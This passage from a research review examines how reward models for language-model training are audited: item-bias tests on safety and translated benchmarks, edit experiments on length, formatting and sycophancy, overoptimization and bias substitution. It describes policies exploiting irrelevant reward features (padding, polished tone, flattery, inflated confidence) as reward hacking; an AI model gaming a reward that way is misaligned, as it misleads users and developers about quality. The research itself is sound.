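| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

The score shifts that Harry and colleagues report do not establish their conclusion that a language model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize vulnerable users and one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them. Adding a profile changes the prompt, so the shifts may apply equally to every reply to that prompt, and equal shifts cancel in policy training. The Skywork and DeBERTa results fit this explanation, since the scores fell by about the same amount for a confident user as for a distressed one. The shifts would matter to a developer who selects training data across prompts. To test whether they would affect a policy, the researchers could score a reassuring reply and a brisk one under each profile and check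 whether the difference between the two scores changes.

It is also unclear whether the scores should have stayed the same. The researchers want language models to adapt to the user's state, for example by reassuring someone anxious, but they also want a response's score not to depend on who receives it. If a brisk answer helps a confident person more than someone who is panicking, a valid reward should be higher for the confident person.

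### Formal tests on AI benchmarks

Researchers have run formal DIF tests on AI benchmarks, where language models are the persons and prompts are the items. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 81 models responded to 398 harmful requests from HarmBench, as scored for a public safety leaderboard. The researchers tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall tendency to refuse differed on particular requests. To limit false alarms, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and flagged an item only if its DIF statistic exceeded the largest one in 95% of them.

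When all requests were combined into a single score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items. Most of these flags probably came from mixing different behaviours. HarmBench includes direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where results depend partly on what a model has memorized. If one company's models do well on copyright requests and another's do well on direct requests, models with equal totals will differ on many items even though no item is flawed. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each of the three types, only one flag remained.

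A reward audit could go wrong in the same way. If "helpfulness" combines accuracy and warmth, matching on an overall score could flag many sound items. The flags disappeared when the researchers matched on narrower scores, but this does not prove that the items are fair. Those scores use the same items that the researchers were testing, so they can absorb real differences between developers. The comparison also had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and models from the same company are not independent.

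A gap in average scores is also weak evidence of DIF. In the audit, closed models passed 78% of the requests on average and open models 51%, but the test flagged no items between these groups. The closed models were more likely to refuse across the full set of requests.

Translation offers a cleaner comparison, because the same models can respond to the same item in several languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five companies on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Its statistical model of whether a response is safe has separate terms for how safe the AI model is, how hard the request is, and how much harder requests are overall in a given language. The remainder, called the cross-lingual safety gap, is DIF for one request in one language.

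The researchers needed anchor prompts to fix the scale. They dropped prompts that were almost always or almost never answered safely, then kept the 40 whose statistical behaviour in other languages was closest to English. Because this selection relies on the responses themselves, they call it a heuristic and allowed the anchors small gaps between languages instead of forcing those gaps to zero.

Some large gaps came from translation errors. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another had turned drugging a drink into stealing one. Overall, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in the other language. Preference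 questions translated for raters in several countries could have both translation errors and mismatches of this kind.

This study found that refusal was mainly one trait, whereas Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench measured several. The difference may come from the models, or from the prompts, since copyright requests behaved most unlike the others in HarmBench. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a single matching score will be enough for new data.

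DIF is also common in translated questions that do have correct answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested just over 100 small open models on grade-school mathematics in 11 languages and on general knowledge in seven. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. On average, 48.3% of the remaining mathematics items and 31.8% of the remaining general-knowledge items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The rates were highest for Swahili and Telugu.

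The average shift in mathematics was 1.14 logits, or about 2.7 on the Educational Testing Service's scale, well above the cut-off for a large effect. Random error inflates an average of absolute differences, so the true average is probably smaller. Even so, DIF seems much more common here than in established school tests. Of the roughly 42,000 questions that Maeda and Lu examined, about 6% had at least moderate DIF between boys and girls. These pupils all read the same English text, and item writers had already tried to remove bias.

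### Choosing a remedy

An item flagged for DIF may need rewording, removal or no change. Cichrová and colleagues explain that DIF points to a second trait that affects the answers, and that the item can stay if this trait is part of what the test is meant to measure. Maeda and Lu found that many words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. In preference data, nurses may disagree with other raters who share their general tastes about which of two medical answers is better, because the nurses notice an error in one. Dropping that pair would remove useful evidence about accuracy.

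For preference labels, the second trait that causes DIF may be another value. Raters matched on their taste for warmth could still differ in how much they care about brevity, so a DIF flag does not prove that anyone misread the question. Ghafouri and colleagues would personalize models if groups value different things, but improve the question if groups interpret it differently.

The wrong remedy can make matters worse. Suppose group B thinks "helpful" excludes tone but likes warm answers as much as group A does. A separate reward for group B would produce cold answers that its members do not want, so the developer should instead rewrite the question and collect the labels again. If both groups understand the question but want different amounts of warmth, rewriting it until they agree would hide a real disagreement. The developer could instead train a reward for each group or predict the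 spread of opinions. If the raters are only meant to apply company policy, the developer could choose one view and say so.

To help tell these cases apart, the developer could show both groups the same two answers and ask which is warmer, which is more informative, which is more helpful and which they would rather receive. If the groups agree on everything except which answer is more helpful, they probably understand that word differently. If they agree on which answer is warmer and more informative but disagree about which they would rather receive, they probably want different things.

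## Experiments that edit one feature of a response

Developers can test whether a feature of a response affects its reward by changing only that feature and scoring the response again. If padding that adds no content raises the score, the reward depends on length. If correcting a serious mistake barely raises the score, the reward depends too little on correctness.

Correlations in existing data, such as the link between length and winning votes, cannot settle either point. Suppose that negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. Comparing the average rewards of positive and negative reviews would then show an effect of sentiment even if the reward model ignored sentiment and penalized only typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use this example to argue for measuring causal effects instead:

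effect = average of [r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without the feature)]

The two versions of the response y should differ only in the edited feature. Because both answer the same prompt, the arbitrary level of the scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Some studies that use causal language still test the effect of length by correlation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained a reward model to separate features that matter from features that do not. They tested it by grouping preferred answers to mathematics problems by length and averaging the rewards in each group. Their model's averages varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the comparison models gave longer answers noticeably lower rewards. But the short and long answers belonged to different problems,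 and harder problems probably need longer answers. Similar averages therefore do not show that padding an answer would leave its reward unchanged.

It is hard to test edited responses on people, because someone who sees four versions of one answer will notice what changed. A reward model scores each response separately, so developers can test thousands of versions. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each.

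### Four versions of one answer

Suppose a developer writes a correct and a wrong answer to one question, pads each without adding content, and gets these invented rewards:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Averaging over the other feature gives the effect of each:

correctness = [(2.0 − 0.8) + (2.6 − 2.2)] / 2 = 0.8
length = [(2.6 − 2.0) + (2.2 − 0.8)] / 2 = 1.0

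The interaction is the difference between what correctness is worth in long answers and in short ones:

interaction = (2.6 − 2.2) − (2.0 − 0.8) = −0.8

Padding therefore raises an answer's score and also reduces the penalty for a mistake. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that raters would choose the correct answer 77% of the time when both answers are short, but only 60% when both are long. The long wrong answer also outscores the short correct one. Fein and colleagues padded only the correct answers to their mathematics questions, so their experiment could not measure this interaction between length and correctness.

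How much correctness should raise the reward depends on what the developer wants. If expert raters would choose the correct answer 95% of the time, the reward gap between correct and wrong versions should be log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, but the gaps here are 1.2 and 0.4. A less demanding standard is that every correct version should score higher than every wrong one, and this reward model doesn't meet that either.

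A real test would average the results over many questions. Reber and colleagues warn that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it, so developers need to decide which effect they want to measure.

### Equally good answers

When an edit leaves quality unchanged, the two versions should tie. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this property specificity and distinguish it from discriminative ability, which is how often the better of two responses scores higher. If u is the true quality of a response and ε is the largest gap that counts as a tie:

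discriminative ability = P(r(A) > r(B) + ε | u(A) > u(B))
specificity = P(|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ε | u(A) = u(B))

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and poor specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole steps worth one reward point each, and each response's score also includes a fixed error, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The errors are too small to push a worse response above a better one, so discriminative ability is 100% when ε is zero. But two equally good responses almost never get the same score, so specificity is zero. At a larger tolerance ε, specificity is ε(2 − ε), which is only 19% when ε is 0.1. Raising ε to two-thirds increases specificity to 89% but reduces discriminative ability between neighbouring steps, which is 1 − ε²/2, to 78%.

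Most benchmarks hide this problem because every item has a winner. RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, includes some prompts with several correct answers, but Viswanathan and colleagues calculate that these make up only a sixteenth of the overall score. They used these prompts to test four public reward models, treating two scores as tied if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread for that prompt:

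| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer. Training on these rewards would push a policy towards naming the more famous champion, although both champions are correct answers.

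The specificity figures may be too low. The researchers assumed that all the wrong answers to a prompt were equally bad, but a reward model could reasonably score a nearly correct answer above a nonsensical one. A wider tolerance would also raise every figure. Still, a gap of 18 points between two correct names is hard to explain as a difference in quality.

To fix this, the researchers estimate how uncertain each score is and give the same reward to responses that probably tie. This raised specificity for all four models. For GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.

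### Separating an effect from chance

A few changed scores could depend on which responses the developer happened to edit. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test. For each labelled pair, it calculates the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), before and after an edit. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. For example, an average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.5.

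To test whether chance could explain the drop in confidence, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If confidence fell on all five pairs, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns would be that extreme, so the probability would be 1/32, or about 3%.

Zang and colleagues applied the test to 26 reward models and ten kinds of edit. Five edits changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five changed the responses by swapping in synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or translating and restructuring it. If no edit mattered, 260 tests at the usual 5% level would still produce about 13 false alarms, so they used a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it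 flags.

The paper reports that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of edit when judging ordinary chat. But its detailed results show a significant drop on both an edited prompt and edited responses for only 15 models, and on at least one edit for 22. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, synonyms in 20, and extra length in only four.

Despite the result for length, the other 22 models may still be sensitive to it. If an edit lengthens both responses by about the same amount, a constant bonus for length cancels out of the difference between their scores. The test also detects only drops in confidence, so it would not flag a model whose confidence rose for a bad reason. Developers can check whether a reward model rewards length by lengthening one response at a time.

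Zang and colleagues also trained policies with five of the most robust reward models and five of the least robust. Across the ten, the audit's risk score had a rank correlation of −0.881 with how well the policies withstood similar disturbances. Choosing models from the extremes inflates this figure. If every policy trained with a robust model had done better than every policy trained with a fragile one, and the order within each group had been random, the expected correlation would be about −0.76.

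### What else a rewrite changes

Language models make these edits cheaply, but they also change things they weren't asked to change. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always fixes typos, whatever feature it is told to edit. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, and the second removes it again but leaves the text tidy. If the feature adds *a* points to the reward model's score and the tidying adds *c*, the first rewrite scores *a* + *c* points above the original and the second scores *c* points above it. Subtracting the second rewrite's score from the first's leaves *a*, the effect of the feature alone.

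To check the method, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel should not affect the reward. One of these reviews scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, mostly because it no longer had the typos, so a single rewrite seemed to show that an opening vowel lowered the score by two points. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Across the dataset, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the simpler methods became less accurate as the typos increased.

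The correction also matters for real reward models. Simple comparisons of responses with and without a feature gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did, and Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Developers built one reward model to correct another's biases, including length bias, but it improved on the other model less than simple comparisons suggested.

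Double rewriting cancels only the changes that GPT-4o makes in both directions. If GPT-4o adds an example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens one, the measured effect of length will include the effect of examples. The method also assumes that tidying changes the reward by the same amount with or without the feature. There is no answer key for whether a rewrite changed only the intended feature, so someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites.

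When the feature is a fixed phrase, developers can add it to responses without rewriting them. In their test of sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF's training data. If they chose the responses independently, the preferred response was the one with the phrase in about 94% of the pairs where only one response had it. They then added the phrase to 30% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the test data. Compared with training on unaltered data, a standard reward model's accuracy fell 11.4 points to 59.2%, while their own model's fell 1.7 points to 70.6%.

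This is good evidence that their model learned less from a planted cue, because the researchers knew exactly what they had planted, but it is weak evidence about sycophancy. The phrase expresses willingness to answer rather than agreement with the user's opinions, so a reward model's scores could be unaffected by it and still be higher for responses that say "You're absolutely right".

Researchers can also edit the reward model instead of the response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the prompt. It then fixes those neurons at their median values to estimate what the rewards would be if the responses did not differ on these features. In one example, a reward model called FsfairX scored a well-formatted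 answer about an invented "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a plain, correct explanation of why leaves change colour. After the edit, it scored the correct explanation higher.

The results were mixed. The edit held 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX at fixed values. On a benchmark's hardest pairs, where the worse response has the more polished style, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. When the preferred response was shorter, the edit raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. Unlike the neuron edit, however, the penalty made FsfairX less accurate when the preferred response was longer. The chosen neurons may carry little of the bias, or other neurons may carry the same information. The researchers selected the neurons by correlation, so fixing their values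 could also remove useful information along with the unwanted feature.

### When length is part of quality

Fein and colleagues require only that length alone should not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, not that the reward ignore length everywhere, because extra length sometimes improves an answer. This standard is easy to apply to mathematics, but in advice or essays it is much harder to tell which words are padding.

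A more general solution is to show people the same edited pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but they mostly agreed with the human majority, conflicting with it on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted with it on more than half of the pairs.

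Across all the features and all the reward models and AI judges, the conflict rate was 39.4%. Some of these conflicts come from noise in the human verdicts. If each person independently picks the better version 75% of the time, a majority of three will be right only 84% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would conflict with 16% of the verdicts. Noise of that size cannot explain rates above 50%. The AI judges also preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

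Human verdicts also help when a rewrite changes more than the intended feature. In the researchers' own example of added length, the rewrite adds a recommendation of "at least 30 minutes daily" and a claim about the hormone cortisol to a sentence about exercise. People saw those additions too, so comparing the reward model with their verdicts is fair even though the effect of length is not isolated. However, the comparison cannot expose a bias that people share with the reward model.

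### Features that nobody suspected

Developers who choose which features to test learn nothing about the others. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to compare two responses that a reward model has scored and propose features that might explain the difference in score. A second step adds each proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The researchers then train the language model on which of its proposals passed.

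Testing in both directions also gives some protection against the rewriter's side effects. If the feature itself adds a to the reward and the rewriter's tidying adds c, then adding the feature changes the reward by a + c and removing it changes the reward by c − a. Adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward only if a is larger than c, so tidying alone cannot make a feature with no effect pass both tests.

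After training, 38% to 48% of suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the proposing model, compared with 19% to 23% for an older method that uses a fixed list of features. The new method therefore finds effects that a fixed list would miss, but most of its suggestions still fail, so each one needs testing. It can suggest only features that a language model can notice and describe.

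*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that does not require a list of irrelevant features. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. Pairs of original and rewritten answers teach the reward model to respond to quality. To teach it to ignore everything else, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so any remaining differences between them, such as length, tone or features nobody has named, should not affect their scores.

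Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% with Gemma 2 9B as the base model. The researchers also tested it on edits that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code, which they had not used in training. It beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of edit. But its accuracy on the edited items was about a fifth lower than on RewardBench, so it remained sensitive to changes that should not matter.

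The tie labels can also be wrong. An irrelevant answer that contains instructions for making a weapon is worse than an irrelevant recipe, and a developer would not want a reward model to score them equally. Crome also depends on its list of qualities. If the list leaves out openness about uncertainty, no edited pair will train the reward model to give it a higher score. Developers who have written down what their labels should measure can check that list more easily than they can guess every irrelevant feature in advance.

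Findings from one reward model may not apply to another. *BiasReducer* (2026) learned separate corrections for different features in five reward models, and the corrections that worked best varied with both the model and the dataset. So a developer who switches to a new reward model, or uses the old one on new kinds of prompts, has to repeat the editing experiments.

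## Prediction and optimization: what happens when the score becomes the target

Editing experiments test a reward model on responses the developer has chosen, so they cannot show whether a policy trained on the reward will be good. A university that selects students by exam can check the exam by correlating its marks with the students' later grades, which test makers call predictive evidence. Developers can similarly check a reward model benchmark by correlating reward models' scores on it with the quality of the policies trained with them.

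### Whether benchmarks predict the policy

Gathering this evidence takes a lot of compute, because every data point requires training a policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the first reward-model benchmark tied to people's opinions of the trained policies. They trained language models with several reward models, put the trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected visitors' votes. Among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

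Newer benchmarks do better, at least for one use. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven ordinary benchmarks. This use, called best-of-N sampling, involves no training. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

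Training results were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, all starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that all scored around 60. They used the best checkpoint from each run, so their results would not show any decline later in training.

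Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely helped when they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper failure. They compared two reward models that write out reasons before choosing a response, as many AI judges do:

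| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on Frick and colleagues' preference data | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct choices on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 59.0% | 40.0% |

The researchers trained the same small language model with each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse while the other kept improving. Lai and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward model's unsound reasons for its preferences. In their example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply, but does so because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such choices could learn to write bullet points.

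One proposed measure, the fidelity score, is the share of cases in which a reward model's choice and its reason are both right. Across the reward models used to train policies, fidelity correlated with the policy's quality at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, and accuracy at only 0.22 to 0.38. Judging from the published scores, though, there were only seven of these reward models. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still predicts policy quality better, but one bad reward model accounts for much of the difference. The fidelity score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote nearly all the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. In addition, a reward model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice.

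### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly. It doesn't measure how far apart their scores are, which policy training depends on. Each update makes a sampled response more likely roughly in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If the policy's usual responses all score about the same, the updates are tiny, even if every ranking is correct.

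*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit is proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the rewards across the policy's own responses, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the limit is ten times higher. The paper also proves that a reward model that works well for one policy can train another very slowly, because the two policies write different responses.

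To test this, the researchers treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the truth and trained five imperfect reward models to imitate it. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate. After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's true reward tended to rise more with reward models that produced more variance (a correlation of 0.83). Its correlation with accuracy on an ordinary preference dataset was −0.51. A negative correlation is expected because the researchers designed the sixth model to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, and they do not suggest that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

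These results concern the early part of training. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the imperfect reward models stopped producing improvements sooner than the true reward did. Accuracy also matters more in best-of-N sampling, where the distances between scores make no difference and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Some errors can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy in which the log-weight of each answer grows at this rate:

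growth = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a policy gives a useless answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and that their true values are 0, 0.6 and 1, for an average of 0.244. The probability of the mediocre answer grows at a rate of 0.39 × (0.6 − 0.244), or 0.139, and that of the excellent answer at 0.01 × (1 − 0.244), or 0.008. The policy therefore shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer and may keep giving it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. The probability of the excellent answer then grows at about 0.010, while that of the mediocre answer shrinks.

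An error can also be nearly harmless at first, if the reward model overrates an answer that the policy almost never gives. Shang and colleagues prove this only for a limited training time, and the answer has to be exponentially rarer as that time grows. A strange response that no audit would include may therefore have no real effect in a short training run but dominate in a longer one.

The researchers used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. For validity, this implies that a reward that measures quality less well can be the better training target. This supports Cizek's view that what a score means and whether to use it are separate questions.

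### What selection does to a correlation

A high correlation between reward and quality can disappear once a policy is optimized for the reward. Suppose a response's reward is the sum of its quality and an irrelevant part, such as credit for a polished tone, and the two are independent and normally distributed. If quality has a variance of 1 on the audit distribution and the credit for tone a variance of 0.23, the correlation between reward and quality is 1/√1.23, or about 0.90, which is a high validity coefficient by the standards of psychological testing.

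Now suppose that the policy can vary its tone far more than the audited responses did, so that the variance due to tone is 2.3. The reward model is the same, and so is the spread of quality. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses:

| | Audit distribution | Policy with a more varied tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with quality | 0.90 | 0.55 |
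| Average gain in reward | 1.96 | 3.21 |
| Average gain in quality | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| Share of the gain that is quality | 81% | 30% |

The developer sees a larger gain in reward but gets a smaller gain in quality. The coefficient of 0.90 was correct, but it applied only to the reward model on one set of responses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

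Quality still rises in this example, because a polished tone costs nothing. Most features become harmful in excess. Suppose the true value of a response is its quality minus 0.1 times the square of its tone, which makes almost no difference on the audit distribution. Under the ideal solution to the training objective, the average of each part rises by its variance divided by β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For the policy with the more varied tone, this gives:

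| β | Gain in reward | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | +0.37 |
| 1 | 3.30 | +0.47 |
| 0.5 | 6.60 | −0.12 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward keeps rising, but the true value peaks and then falls below its starting point. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it also occurs without training. When Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 programs, many of the models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad program that happens to score well.

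### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

A developer who notices that a policy is padding its answers can subtract a length penalty from the reward. The corrected reward still contains other irrelevant features, many of them correlated with length, so the policy may exploit one of those more strongly than before. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines this effect, which the researchers call bias substitution.

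The arithmetic is simple if the features are normally distributed. When a correction lowers the reward's weight on length by w, the trained policy's average confidence changes by:

change in confidence = −w × (covariance of length and confidence in the starting model) / β

Let w be 0.5 and β be 1. Hedges add words, so a starting model's shorter answers may also be more confident. If the covariance between length and confidence is −0.6, the correction raises average confidence by 0.3. The same correction leaves average confidence unchanged for a starting model whose length and confidence are unrelated.

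To look for this in practice, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024, with a leading public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) and ran each version four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
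| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but made the policy less accurate and more confident. The policy's confidence also became less predictive of whether its answers were correct. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged from the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes.

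The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that a check on length would miss, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the penalty may have hurt accuracy directly, for instance by cutting useful intermediate steps. However, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have found no loss.

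Sycophancy did not change detectably either, although the researchers had separate evidence that it might. They studied 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, but the policy will not necessarily exploit such a correlation.

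### Why the audit cannot tell

The researchers classify corrections by two results, the change in the policy's true quality and whether any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one has shifted:

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
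| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof constructs four cases with different starting models but the same reward model, correction, audited responses and β, so every audit score is also the same. Training leads to a different one of the four outcomes in each case. Knowing the true quality of every audited response would not help, since that is also the same in all four cases.

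The example of length and confidence helps explain the theorem. The correction's effect depends on how the two features vary together in the starting model, and an audit on a fixed benchmark contains no information about that model. If the audited responses come from the starting model, however, the developer can compare those that score highest before the correction with those that score highest after it. Selecting the highest-scoring responses approximates a small amount of training.

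Even then, a second problem would not show up in some audit scores. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. A correction often changes the scale of the rewards, so it can make the policy drift further without affecting any score based on rankings.

An audit is especially uninformative when it tests the feature that a correction targeted. A standard correction for length uses regression to estimate how much the reward rises with each extra word in the audit data, then subtracts that amount for each word. Repeating the regression on the same data will give a slope of zero, whatever happens to the policy.

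The researchers found such a case when they retested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the rewards. They first pooled responses to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them were more biased than before. Policy training depends on comparisons within prompts, so the pooled figure was the wrong one to check. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to select answers to grade-school mathematics questions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

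A companion theorem identifies evidence that is sufficient. A developer can classify the outcome by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the corrected reward, and measuring the change in true quality and in every irrelevant feature. The proof is short because these are the quantities that define the outcomes in the first place. Its practical value is as a list of what to report, and very few studies report it. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training:

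| Evidence about the trained or selected responses | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True quality rose, but the work did not report the necessary changes in other features | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true quality | 13 |

Two of the five corrections are in the first row because of the researchers' own retests. One is Fein and colleagues' method for removing unwanted directions from a reward model, which still improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models. The survey shows that the published evidence for the other 25 corrections is also compatible with some form of substitution, but it does not show that those corrections failed.

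### What the remedy requires

To apply the companion theorem, a developer has to list the irrelevant features in advance. The researchers suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but a policy might shift to something nobody thought to measure, such as flattering anecdotes. They accept that a clean result would rule out substitution only among the measured features. Methods that search for unsuspected features, such as RewardExplainer, could extend the list but would never complete it.

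The list must also classify each feature as wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant, but length is only partly relevant. The researchers' definition would usually count such a feature as relevant, so their test would miss substitutions towards it. The test also compares only averages, so it might show no change in confidence for a policy that became overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history. In real data, no feature stays exactly the same, so the developer has to decide which shifts are small enough to ignore.

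Measuring true quality is the harder requirement. If developers could do it easily, they would not need a reward model. But this check requires scores for only a sample of responses, while training may require them for millions. With 1,000 factual questions for each policy, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 15-point fall on TriviaQA but not a one-point fall. Advice and essays have no answer key, so developers would have to use expert judgements or users' later outcomes, and validate those measures too.

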